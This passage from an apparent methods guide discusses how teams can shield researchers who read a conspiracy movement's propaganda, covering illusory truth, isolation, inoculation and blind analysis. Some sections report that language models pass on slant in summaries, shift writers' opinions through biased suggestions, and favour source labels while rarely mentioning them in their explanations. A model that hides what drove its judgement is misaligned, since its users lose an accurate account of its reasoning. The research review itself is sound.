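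However, some evidence suggests that crude propaganda can make models less likely to endorse a message. Antelmi and colleagues asked six small models how likely they were to endorse thousands of tweets about the war in Ukraine. Without a political role, the models rated tweets containing slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear about 2.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.9 for plain tweets. When the prompt told them to answer as a right-leaning user, the difference disappeared and both kinds scored about 3.4. The experiment measured reactions to single messages, so it doesn't show what happens after 400 of them.

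A model whose answers have shifted may also write a slanted summary, and summaries can distort the source for other reasons. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) found that summaries of news interviews and product reviews changed the tone of the source in 21.86 per cent of cases. The models were small or old, and many of the changes were towards neutral, which may be what a team wants. But some summaries made neutral interviews negative. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) found that several models put more framing into news summaries than human writers did, even on science and public health. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), the role given to models summarising legal texts affected what they included and whom the summaries favoured.

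Summaries may also make the material look more certain or more uniform than it is. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) reviews evidence that models can amplify the majority view in a set of opinions, weaken minority views and omit details that limit a conclusion. If three of the 400 plant messages contain an admission that the evidence is thin, a summary may well leave those admissions out.

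Each of these studies tests one step, but together they suggest that a summariser can pass on the slant it was meant to filter out, in calmer language that readers have less reason to distrust. Running several copies of the model is a weak safeguard. When Hu and colleagues took a majority vote of five runs, the groups of models still accepted between 59.6 and 75.0 per cent of the rumours. A further model that reviewed the five reports alongside the original posts accepted between 57.7 and 69.5 per cent. The copies all read the same posts and tended to make the same mistake, so their agreement added little evidence.

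Models do have one advantage over human readers, in that a team can start them afresh. The team can give each plant message to a new session, so that earlier messages don't affect how the model reads later ones, and ask for specific items, such as the documents the message cites, instead of an overall impression. To test for drift in a longer session, the team can ask the model at the start and end how probable the plant claim is. People should also compare some of the output with the originals. If a fifth of the summaries distort their source, a random sample of 15 will include at least one distorted summary about 96 per cent of the time, although the checker still has to recognise the distortion.

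### Isolating the material, not the reader

The most serious mistake a team can make with this method is to isolate the reader along with the messages. A cautious manager can easily do this by accident, by giving one person a locked room, telling her not to discuss the work with anyone, and excusing her from meetings so that she won't influence the others. Most of what she hears about the subject then comes from the messages, and the people most likely to notice a change in her stop seeing her.

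Groups that want to control their members isolate them for much the same reason. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?*, a survey of Italian psychologists, found that they described abusive groups most often in terms of manipulation and control, and almost as often in terms of isolation. *Perceptions of Psychological Coercion and Human Trafficking in the West Midlands* describes a framework of coercion that Albert Biderman developed from the study of interrogation. The framework begins with the loss of social support and contact and a growing dependence on the captor.

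People who are being manipulated can drift away from their friends while still seeing them occasionally. González, Moyano and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of Psychological Manipulation in the Process of Violent Radicalization*, analysed court and police documents about the group that attacked Barcelona and Cambrils in August 2017, killing 16 people. An imam had drawn nine young men into the group. Some of them stopped meeting their friends to play football, and the group came to share housing, meals and trips. Yet they kept their smartphones, and a witness saw two of them at a sports ground four days before the attacks. Of the mentions of manipulation that the researchers coded in the documents, 14 per cent concerned control of information and only about 5 per cent concerned isolation. These percentages do not measure how much each technique contributed.

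Research on abusive relationships explains more clearly why isolation is dangerous. The men interviewed for *Experiences and Impacts of Intimate Partner Violence Against Men in Northern Ireland* lost touch with people who might have helped them escape, and isolation reinforced the idea that they could trust only the abusive partner. Losing friends can also make it harder to give up a false belief for good. In *'I think youtube's turning me into a flat earther'*, a study of former conspiracy theorists, one participant had seen other flat-earthers leave and then return, partly because they were lonely.

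The evidence all suggests that isolation is risky, though a few quiet weeks in an office may do no harm. Cults are an imperfect comparison because nobody on a research team is trying to make the reader dependent. The moderators in Phoenix, who couldn't discuss their work with friends or family, are a closer example. Outsiders can also notice things that professionals miss, as the Dutch patient's sister did when she recognised a relapse and the staff did not.

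A reader who talks freely may spread the material, as the flat-earther in Phoenix tried to, so some restriction on what she says is reasonable. She shouldn't forward the messages or rehearse their arguments in conversation. But she can tell a colleague that she is starting to trust the movement, or tell her partner that the work is making her angry, without repeating anything that would persuade them. If she begins recruiting colleagues, the team can stop her from discussing the plant claim with them and still spend time with her.

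A team should therefore isolate the material while keeping the researcher who reads it in as much contact with other people as possible. The messages stay on one computer, which she uses at fixed hours and never takes home. For the rest of the day she does other work with people who haven't read the messages, and she keeps going to meetings. Her friends and family should know what kind of work she is doing and who to call if she seems different.

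## How to read: the task, the warnings and the amount

What a reader does with each message may matter as much as how many she reads. Psychologists have tested this on people who handle such material for a living, but they have not tested most of the other safeguards on them.

Their experiments concern the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to judge a statement truer if they have encountered it before. Typically, people read a list of statements while doing some task, such as rating how interesting each one is. Later they rate the truth of a list that mixes the old statements with new ones, and on average they rate the old ones as truer. This happens even with statements that contradict what they know, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". Neither higher intelligence nor payment for correct answers reduces the effect much.

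### Why repetition makes a claim seem truer

The usual explanation is fluency, or how easily people take something in. A sentence is easier to process the second time, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. Fluency can also mislead them without repetition. Calio, Musch and Nadarevic describe an experiment in which people were more likely to believe a statement when its colour stood out clearly from the background.

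The other explanation is that a person has to connect the things a statement mentions to understand it, and doing so strengthens the links between them in memory. The statement then seems more coherent, and therefore truer, the next time the person reads it. Some links, like the one between "student" and "teacher", are already strong, while others, like the one between "sailor" and "secretary", are weak. Both explanations may be right, because well-linked ideas are also easier to process.

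If ease alone explained the effect, it should be limited to the repeated sentence and others like it. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) reports three experiments, with 1,020 people, that tested whether it spreads further. Participants read some statements and later judged different ones that the first set implied were true or false. For example, one pair combined the claim that no American astronaut had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986 with the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. Readers can see the contradiction only if they work out that Columbia had a crew.

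Reading the first kind of statement affected ratings of the second. Mikell and Powell take this as evidence that exposure changes people's beliefs as well as how familiar a sentence feels. If they are right, a message about a faulty valve could change a plant reader's opinion of the regulator even if it never mentions the regulator. The general questions in her baseline record would help detect that change.

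### Two experiments with professional moderators

After Newton's report from Phoenix, *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested whether exposure alone could change moderators' beliefs. The participants worked for TaskUs, which moderates content for large technology firms, and most were in India or the Philippines.

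In the first experiment, 199 moderators took part during their shifts. Each rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones.

The moderators judged 45.3 per cent of the new headlines true and 48.5 per cent of the repeated ones, a rise of 3.2 percentage points, or about half a headline per moderator. Repetition had a similar effect on true and false headlines. One earlier look raised ratings by only 0.10 points on the six-point accuracy scale. True headlines scored 0.66 points higher than false ones, so the moderators could still tell them apart to some extent.

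The second experiment used 239 other moderators: 134 began by rating interest, as before, and 105 began by rating accuracy. Repeated false headlines scored 0.09 points higher than new ones in the interest group, but this rise disappeared in the accuracy group. The estimated difference between the groups was 0.15 points, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.28, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Larger experiments with the general public, 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines, had similar results.

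Everything happened in one sitting, so these experiments don't show whether the protection lasts until the next day. They also involve a conflict of interest, because four of the eight authors worked for TaskUs, which recruited the moderators, and a fifth worked for Google. TaskUs' *The Hidden Impact of Misinformation on Moderators* presents the study as the work of the company's own research division. An employer would like to hear that a cheap change of instructions solves the problem. But the researchers registered their plans in advance and published their data, and a moderation company might have preferred not to find that exposure affects its workers' beliefs.

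### First tasks, warnings and labels

The moderator results fit a much larger body of research. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They measured the effect with Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (average rating of repeated statements − average rating of new ones) / standard deviation

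The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary, and dividing by it lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. *J* corrects for small samples and is about 0.97 for 30 participants. If the standard deviation were 0.8 points, a *g* of 0.5 would mean that repetition added about 0.4 points.

The overall effect was small (*g* = 0.37) after an adjustment for signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing from the literature. For headlines alone, *g* was 0.17, perhaps because people read news more warily than trivia. The table shows how *g* varied with what happened when people first saw the statements.

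| First encounter with the statement | *g* |
|---|---|
| People judged whether it was true | 0.10 |
| They did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| They only read or heard it | 0.47 |
| They had a warning that some statements might be false | 0.34 |
| They had no such warning | 0.44 |
| They saw a cue that this statement was false | −0.18 |
| They saw no cue | 0.43 |
| They saw a cue that it was true | 0.70 |

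When people judged truth first, the remaining effect was so small that it may have been zero. This matters to a research team because most of its ordinary work is unrelated to judging truth. Someone coding a message for shaming, or a moderator checking a post against a rulebook, reads the text closely without asking whether it is true.

The warnings made no reliable difference once Ye and colleagues controlled for other differences between the studies. They may still help, since many studies did not report whether participants were warned, and in one earlier study a warning before reading did reduce the effect. But a team shouldn't rely on a propaganda notice on the folder.

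Even labelling each claim may not be enough. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) had 527 people read claims about products from invented brands. Some claims had a bright red "Advertising" label and others a blue "Study" label. The labels had no significant effect on how true people later found the claims. It also didn't matter whether advertisements made up 20 or 60 per cent of what they read.

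Cues that a particular statement was false worked much better. On average they reversed the effect, so people rated those statements as less true than new ones. The largest reversals came from telling people which statements were false after they had read the whole list. Simple labels had no reliable effect, though some of these comparisons rest on only a few results. These cues also require someone to know that the claim is false, so the plant team can use one for the story about a secret society controlling the weather, but not for the claim about hidden deaths.

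### How long a first judgement protects

Judging whether statements are true may help only readers who know enough to judge. In Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh's *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, students rated statements and then took a quiz that showed which of the facts they knew. Some students had judged truth from the start. The table gives the average truth ratings, out of six, that they later gave to false statements.

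| | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| The student knew the right answer | 2.44 | 2.32 |
| The student did not know it | 3.87 | 4.02 |

Repetition made these students more inclined to believe a falsehood only when they didn't know the right answer. The same pattern appeared in a further experiment with two days between the first and second ratings.

The product study complicates this. Its brands were invented, so nobody could have known anything about them. Yet when 519 new participants judged each claim as they read it, repetition had no significant effect on their later ratings. But they gave those ratings only about a minute after the first reading ended. Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes remembered their earlier verdicts, and such memories fade. In Nadarevic and Erdfelder's *Initial judgment task and delay of the final validity-rating task* (2014), the repetition effect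 was absent ten minutes after people judged truth but present after a week.

Ye and colleagues say the protection a first judgement gives disappears after about two days. That may be too pessimistic for claims the reader can recognise as false, since the students were still protected against those after two days. For claims the reader can't assess, a first judgement probably helps for less than a week.

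The effect of repetition also weakens over time. *The Trajectory of Truth* compared delays of up to a month and found that the effect shrank as the delay grew but was present at every interval. This gives some support to the plant team's 14-day pause before publishing or donating, but suggests that two weeks won't remove the effect completely.

### A routine for the plant team

When the plant reader opens a message, she first picks out the factual claims that are new to her and writes down how likely each one is to be true. She can write "can't tell", and often should, because she knows little about valves or death rates. She then codes the message for its tactics. Afterwards, preferably the same day, she or a colleague looks up the claims that can be checked and records the results. This gives her knowledge that her first judgement seems to need to protect her for more than a short time.

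Part of her log might look like this:

| Question | First judgement | Where to check | Result | Times met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a valve fail on 3 March? | 0.50 | Inspection records | Yes, according to a report dated 5 March | 6 |
| Did a worker die on 9 March? | 0.20 | Death registry | No matching certificate so far | 11 |
| Did the failed valve cause a death? | Can't tell | An independent engineer | Not yet checked | 4 |

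The log phrases claims as questions because repetition then has much less effect on how true people find them, as Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) found in three experiments. The effect was also weaker in a version where people first read the claims as questions and later judged them as ordinary statements. Rereading "Did a worker die on 9 March?" is therefore probably safer than rereading "A worker died on 9 March".

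Even so, the log repeats the movement's claims, so it could make them more familiar. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* tested whether repeating a false claim to correct it makes people believe it more. It did in one experiment but not in the next. After a week, though, the familiarity may have cancelled out the benefit of the correction. The reader should review her results every couple of days, and always read the answer with the question.

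The researcher should do every check, even when she feels sure. According to *The illusory certainty*, repeating a statement makes people more confident in their judgement of its truth, whether or not it is true.

Checking claims takes most of the extra time. Suppose the 400 messages contain 150 different factual claims, of which 60 can be checked. The first judgements would take 25 minutes at ten seconds each, while the checks would take 20 hours at 20 minutes each. If the team doesn't have time for all the checks, it should start with the claims that recur most and those that would change its conclusion.

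A first judgement can also introduce bias. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, asked 403 Americans to rate political headlines. Judging truth first removed the effect of repetition on false headlines. But Democrats and Republicans rated headlines that suited their own party at 2.77 out of four on average, and those that suited the other party at 2.21. People who scored higher on a reasoning test were slightly more biased this way. A plant reader who dislikes the movement may mark its true claims as unlikely, so the team should treat her first judgement as a guess until someone has checked it.

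The remaining step, limiting repeats, probably helps less than it seems. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and asked a week later how true they were. Ratings rose with repetition, but each further repetition added less, and the total rise was roughly proportional to log(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of earlier encounters.

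On such a curve, a claim that the reader has met 20 times gets log 21 / log 41, or about 82 per cent, of the boost it would get from 40 encounters. Four encounters give 43 per cent. If repetition affects these messages as it affects trivia, halving the reading from 40 encounters to 20 removes less than a fifth of the effect. The team gains more by keeping a claim away from people who don't need to see it. A reader who does need to see it can skip later passages that add nothing to the team's log, as long as a computer search has checked them for new names, dates and documents.

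None of these experiments resembles spending three weeks reading 400 recruitment messages. They mostly use single sentences on topics few participants care about, while a recruitment message can develop an argument over several pages and a recruiter can become a friend. The effects are also small. Repetition added about three percentage points to the share of headlines that moderators judged true, so it is unlikely to explain most of a reader's move from 0.10 to 0.40.

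### Writing the best case for the material

The reader's own arguments could cause some of that shift in opinion. A good report often has to set out the movement's case as strongly as possible, and whoever writes that section spends days looking for reasons to believe it.

Arguing for a position can move a person's own opinion towards it, which psychologists call self-persuasion. Janis and King (1954), in *The Influence of Role Playing on Opinion Change*, had students take turns giving a talk in favour of an assigned position while others listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers' opinions moved further towards the position than the listeners' did. In a follow-up two years later, students who improvised a speech changed their opinions more than those who read out a prepared script. A likely reason is that people who improvise choose the arguments they find most convincing and have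 little time to think of objections.

Arguments written on request are weak evidence, as are the movement's own messages, because a capable writer could produce either whether or not the claim was true. A fact that turns up along the way, such as a missing inspection report, is an exception and belongs in the log.

AI writing assistants can have a similar effect by suggesting arguments. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to favour one side. These people tended to argue for that side, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had moved in the same direction.

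Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Biased suggestions that appeared as people typed changed the writers' attitudes more than similar arguments shown as ordinary text. Most participants didn't notice the bias, and warning them about it before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect. An assistant that has the plant messages in its context may well suggest the movement's arguments, so whoever writes the best case should not use one.

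The team could give this job to someone who won't judge whether the claim is true and who will work from the log, not the messages. If the reader has to do it herself, her record holder should ask for her credence before and after. She should also write the strongest reply the same day. That seems sensible, but these experiments didn't test whether it undoes the effect.

### Inoculation

A team can also try to help its readers resist persuasion before they begin. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people resist persuasion better if they have already seen a weak version of it with a rebuttal, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. He and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this in 1961 on beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Students who had read objections to a belief and answers to them held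 on to it better when it was later attacked than students who had read only arguments in its favour.

This version of inoculation suits beliefs that the team has good reason to protect, so the team shouldn't use it against the claim about hidden deaths, which is still an open question.

More recent work teaches people to recognise techniques instead. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek and colleagues made short videos about tactics such as scapegoating and false choices. In laboratory studies, the videos helped people recognise the tactics. When the researchers ran them as YouTube advertisements, viewers were about 5 per cent better at recognising a tactic soon afterwards. The plant team could likewise use two or three invented messages, including one that shames the reader and one that lists only the inspections that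 found faults. A short note would explain what each message does and what it leaves out.

The benefit of such a briefing may not last as long as the project. In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), Maertens and colleagues had people play *Bad News*, a game in which they practise the tricks of a fake-news publisher. Players who took regular tests afterwards still rated fake headlines as less reliable three months later. In a second experiment without regular tests, the effect was no longer significant after two months. A team should therefore repeat the briefing, or quiz its readers every week or two.

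Researchers also disagree about whether inoculation makes people more accurate or only more suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, and found that players became more likely to call any headline false but no better at telling true ones from fake ones. A later meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues of 33 experiments with more than 37,000 people found that inoculation improved this ability without making people more suspicious in general. The larger analysis deserves more weight, but it covers news headlines and doesn't show how a particular briefing will affect eight people reading about a chemical plant.

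The team can test its own briefing by having readers rate 20 claims about other industrial accidents before and after it. The team has confirmed ten of these claims and disproved the other ten. Suppose readers' average credence falls from 0.40 to 0.25 in the false claims and from 0.70 to 0.55 in the true ones. The gap is still 0.30, so the briefing has made readers harder to convince but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

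## Blinding readers and analysts

After a briefing or a change of task, the reader still knows whose messages she is reading and which side her team is studying, and either fact can bias her. The team can hide several things from her, but not the argument itself, since she has to know what a message says to assess it.

| Hidden fact | From whom | Bias it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote a message | Coders | Scoring the author's reputation instead of the text |
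| Which side the client favours | Coders and the analyst | Giving the client the answer it wants |
| Which messages are under study and which are there for comparison | Coders | Looking harder for tricks in the messages under study |
| Which way the results point | The analyst, until she has fixed her method | Choosing the method that gives the answer she likes |

### How physicists hide the answer

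Physicists have the most experience of hiding results from the people who analyse them. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* gives an early example. Dunnington was measuring the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass, and he needed to know an angle in his apparatus to calculate it. He asked his machinist to choose an angle around 340 degrees, and didn't measure it accurately until he was ready to publish. Until then he couldn't work out the ratio, so he couldn't nudge it towards the value he expected.

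Blinding prevents a bias that can affect even honest researchers. A physicist who gets a surprising result looks for mistakes, while one who gets the expected result is tempted to stop looking, so mistakes that lead to the expected answer go unnoticed. Roodman cites a set of published measurements of particle lifetimes that agreed more closely than they should have, since chance would produce such close agreement only 1.5 per cent of the time.

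The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab used several layers of blinding. It measured how the spin of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, turns in a magnetic field.

1. Physicists outside the collaboration set the clock that timed the data slightly wrong. It ran at a secret rate between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz instead of 40, according to the *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026). *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022) adds that only two people knew the true rate. The range of possible rates was nearly 400 times as wide as the uncertainty in the final result, so nobody could tell whether the data agreed with theory.
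2. Five groups analysed the data separately. Each group's result also contained its own secret offset, so the groups couldn't steer towards one another's answers.
3. After independent reviewers had checked the analyses, the groups switched to a shared offset and compared results. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, report that this exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses behind the final average, which the groups then corrected.
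4. Once every part of the analysis was final, the collaboration learned the true clock rate and calculated the answer.

*Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) describes an unwritten rule that physicists change nothing after this last step, "unless people would regard you as stupid not to do so". They might make an exception if, for instance, every apparent sign of dark matter had turned up at midnight on the first weekend of the month.

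In 2015, the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter proposed that other sciences adopt blind analysis. As MacCoun explained in an interview with Stanford News (2015), a computer disguises the results by adding random noise, shifting them by a fixed amount or scrambling their labels. The researchers settle how to analyse the data before they see the real results. They can still run further analyses afterwards, but must report them as "post-blind", and readers should trust these less. MacCoun considers blind analysis particularly valuable for highly politicised subjects.

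### Blind analysis of coded messages

The plant team could use a version that psychologists have developed. In *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025) divide the work between a data manager and an analyst. Suppose coders have scored 80 of the movement's messages and 80 similar messages from its opponents for manipulation. The data manager pairs each of the movement's messages with an opposing one and flips a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap their labels. Any remaining difference between the two labeled groups should then be due to chance.

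The analyst works out her method on this scrambled file. She can still see how often coders disagreed or left a score blank, because scrambling the labels doesn't affect that. She then files a written plan, receives the true labels and runs the analysis as planned.

The analyst's choices can decide the result. Suppose that 12 of the movement's 80 messages repeat the same threat almost word for word and score 9 out of 10, while the other 68 average 5. The opposing messages also average 5 and contain no repeats. If the analyst counts all 12 threats, the movement averages 5.6 and looks more manipulative than its opponents. If she counts the threat once, the movement averages about 5.1 and the two sides look much the same. Both rules are defensible, and an analyst who could see the labels might sincerely prefer the one that fit her opinion of the movement. If the labels are scrambled, she can't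 tell which side either rule would favour.

Some evidence suggests that analysis blinding helps researchers keep to their plans better than preregistration does. In *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023), 120 teams answered the same questions with the same data. Sixty-one teams preregistered their analysis, and 59 developed theirs on disguised data. The teams using disguised data departed from their plans less often and in fewer respects, and both methods took about the same time. The comparison doesn't show which group's conclusions were more accurate.

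However, scrambling the labels doesn't correct bias in the scores themselves. Physicists measuring muons don't risk being persuaded by their material, but a coder who has come to sympathise with the movement may score its messages leniently. Even the best analysis will then carry that bias into the results.

### How much a name changes a judgement

A party's name can also bias coders. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) had ten coders judge whether 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos were for or against immigration. Each statement was randomly attributed to one of four parties or to none. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) reports that attributing a statement to the Greens made coders 22 percentage points more likely to call it favourable to immigration. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers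 repeated the original analysis, a label from the far-right Freedom Party had the opposite effect, although the original abstract describes that result in the reverse direction. Labels from the two mainstream parties made no difference.

The coders seem to have relied on the party's name when a statement was ambiguous. That is a sensible way to guess what a politician means, but it means the scores partly measure what the coders already thought of the party.

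Authors' names also affect experts' judgements of quality. For *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent out an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, his little-known former student. They invited about 3,300 researchers to review it, according to *Pandora's Box*. Seeing Smith's name made people more willing to accept the invitation, so the cleanest comparison is among reviewers who had agreed before seeing any name. The team then randomly showed these reviewers the paper with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The share recommending rejection was 23 per cent with Smith's name, 48 per cent with no name and 65 per cent with Inoua's.

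Language models have similar biases, so a team that uses one as a coder needs to mask the model's files too. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) collected 192,000 ratings from four models. One model, Deepseek Reasoner, gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85 per cent when the author was described as "a person" and zero when the author was described as "a person from China". Newer models also react to labels, though usually much less. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current models to grade the writing in four documents and changed only the author named in the filename. The average effects were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 points out of ten, but one document's grade varied by up to 0.85 points.

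Asking a model to explain its score won't reliably reveal the problem. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that models often favoured answers with certain source labels but rarely mentioned the label in their explanations. The plant team should therefore give each message a random number as its filename.

### Testing the plant team's blind

The plant team matches 80 of the movement's messages with 80 from a campaign that defends the regulator, choosing pairs of similar length, date and format. A colleague who won't do any coding removes names, symbols and account details, mixes the messages and keeps the record of which campaign each came from. The coders know they are reading propaganda from two campaigns, but they don't know which one the team is studying.

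The second set of messages also helps the team tell whether a coder is lenient towards both sides or only towards the movement. Suppose most coders give both sides an average of 6 out of 10 for manipulation. A coder who gives both sides an average of 4 is more lenient, but her scores still compare the sides fairly. One who gives the movement 4 and its opponents 6 may have begun to sympathise with the movement.

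Even with the names masked, a message that accuses the regulator of hiding deaths obviously comes from the movement's side. For some tactics, the team can hide the side by showing coders only single sentences. For example, "If you stay silent, you share the blame" could come from either campaign. This doesn't work for a tactic that depends on the whole message, such as listing only the inspections that found faults.

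To test the blind, the team divides the 160 messages into 40 packets of four, with two from each side. Forty temporary coders each code one packet and then guess which campaign the team is studying. If the blind works, about 20 should guess correctly, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.2. If 27 do, the score is 2.2 standard deviations above chance. Luck alone would produce a score of 27 or more only about 2 per cent of the time, so the team should conclude that the blind has failed.

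The coders may have guessed correctly without any clue in the messages, perhaps because researchers study protest movements more often than a regulator's defenders. The blinding has still failed, since a coder's belief about the study's purpose can bias her coding wherever the belief came from. A score of 13 or less is also a bad sign, because it suggests that the coders share a mistaken belief. In either case, the team should ask the coders why they guessed as they did and remove any clues it can.

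A score near 20 is only mildly reassuring. If the messages contained enough clues for coders to be right 60 per cent of the time, a group of 40 would reach 27 correct guesses only about one time in five. The guesses also have to come from different people, because four coders who each guessed ten times might repeat their first answer, leaving the team with four guesses instead of 40. The regular coders should guess when they finish, because they read far more and have more chances to notice something, but all four would be right by luck one time in 16.

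### Style, and the loss of a useful warning

People and software can recognise a writer's style even when the text carries no name. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built a program that accurately inferred who had written news articles. Rewriting a text makes this harder. *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting blog posts and reviews with a language model reduced a standard measure of success at identifying the writers by 60 to 70 per cent, while largely preserving the meaning.

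But a rewritten message, like the paraphrases discussed earlier, loses the angry or shaming language the coders need to record, and its claims may change too. A simpler precaution is to choose coders who have never followed either campaign and won't recognise its usual phrases.

A more serious problem with hiding a source's name is that the name can protect a reader from believing forgeries. Suppose a message reproduces a document recording a death at the plant, and the reader starts with a credence of 0.10 (odds of 1:9) that the regulator hid a death. If the sender rarely forges documents, this one might be 18 times as likely to appear when the regulator hid a death as when it didn't. The odds become 18:9, and her credence should rise to about 0.67. If the sender often forges documents, this one might be only twice as likely to appear, and her credence should rise to about 0.18. A reader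 who doesn't know the sender can't tell which ratio to use, and may believe a forgery she would otherwise have doubted.

It is less clear how much real readers benefit from knowing the source. Rejections rose from 48 to 65 per cent when reviewers saw Inoua's name, which shows that a name can make people more critical, but Inoua was an unknown economist, not an unreliable source. The "Advertising" labels described earlier made no significant difference to belief. The team can label a claim as false only after checking it, but it can at least warn coders that both campaigns use manipulation without revealing which one is under study.

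The comparison messages also double the propaganda each coder reads, from 80 pieces to 160. The effects of the two sides may partly cancel out, but a coder could also end up believing one of them, or distrusting everyone who writes about the plant. Replacing the opposing messages with something harmless, such as advertisements for garden furniture, would avoid the extra exposure, but every coder would immediately know which messages the team was studying.

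Blinding therefore protects the results more than it protects the reader. A coder who doesn't know who wrote a message still takes in its argument, and scrambling the labels afterwards doesn't undo any effect the argument had on her.

### When to blind and when to disclose

The team should hide the source while people code tactics, since the source shouldn't affect whether a message shames its reader. Once a coder has submitted her final scores and her guess about the study, the team should tell her who wrote the messages and which claims proved false. If the coding will take weeks, the team can tell her after each batch, although she will then know the answer when she codes later batches. The team could give the later batches to a new coder or accept a weaker blind. A coder who seems to be changing her mind should learn the sources immediately, even if that means discarding her remaining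 scores.

A reader judging whether a claim is true needs to know its source, because the source is part of the evidence. She can first assess the argument without knowing the source and write down her credence, then learn the source and write down her revised credence. If it falls from 0.40 to 0.18, her colleagues can see how much her judgment depends on the source's reputation and check whether the source deserves that reputation.

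Someone also has to know the sources from the start in case a message reports an immediate danger. Medical researchers once objected that blind analysis could endanger patients, because nobody would notice in time that a treatment was hurting them. In the interview with Stanford News, MacCoun proposed a separate monitoring team that isn't blind. In the plant study, the colleague who keeps the key can do this job, adding the sender's name to any urgent report before it goes to someone who can check it.

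## Review by people who have not read the material

Hiding names and labels doesn't stop an argument from misleading the researcher who reads it, so someone else has to check her conclusions. Another person who has read the messages would know what they say, but the same arguments may have misled him too.

### Why a second opinion can fail

Suppose each of two readers has a 20 per cent chance of accepting an unfounded claim. If their errors are independent, both will accept it 4 per cent of the time (0.20 × 0.20). This rises to 12 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20 per cent if anything that fools one also fools the other, in which case the second reader adds nothing. Most pairs probably fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap.

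Larger panels have the same problem. If the errors of every pair of readers have a correlation of ρ, averaging the estimates of *n* equally accurate readers is only as good as averaging the estimates of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, eight readers are worth about 1.8 independent readers, and even a thousand are worth slightly less than two. If all eight members of the plant team read the messages and agree, their agreement may therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks.

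A reviewer who has never seen the messages will also make mistakes, but is less likely to make the same ones as the researcher. The reviewer still needs something to check. In a report on the extremism research environment, Allington (2023) notes that researchers share too little data, which makes it hard for people who rely on their findings to seek second opinions.

### The reviewer's dilemma

The reviewer has to hear the reader's new reasons to judge whether they are good, and this exposes him to the material. The reader's version may even be more persuasive than the original, because she has probably dropped the crudest messages, she knows which arguments will appeal to her colleagues, and the reviewer trusts her more than he would trust a stranger.

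A reviewer who has not read the material can report that the researcher has changed her mind, but he can't judge whether she was right to unless he listens to her reasoning. If he listens and agrees with her, the team can't be sure whether he has confirmed her reasoning or made the same mistake.

His agreement is still some evidence that her reasons are sound. Suppose the team gives her reasons an even chance of being sound, and a reviewer working from the official records would approve 80 per cent of sound cases and 10 per cent of unsound ones. His approval should then raise the team's confidence in her reasons from 50 to 89 per cent. If she argues her case to him in person, he might still approve 80 per cent of sound cases but also 50 per cent of unsound ones, and his approval should then raise their confidence only to 62 per cent. Limiting his exposure is therefore worthwhile even if the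 team can't eliminate it.

### Reviewing the work or the reasons

A reviewer is safest when he checks how the reader worked without hearing what convinced her. He can still see whether she looked up the claims she logged, followed the sampling plan and kept to the 14-day pause.

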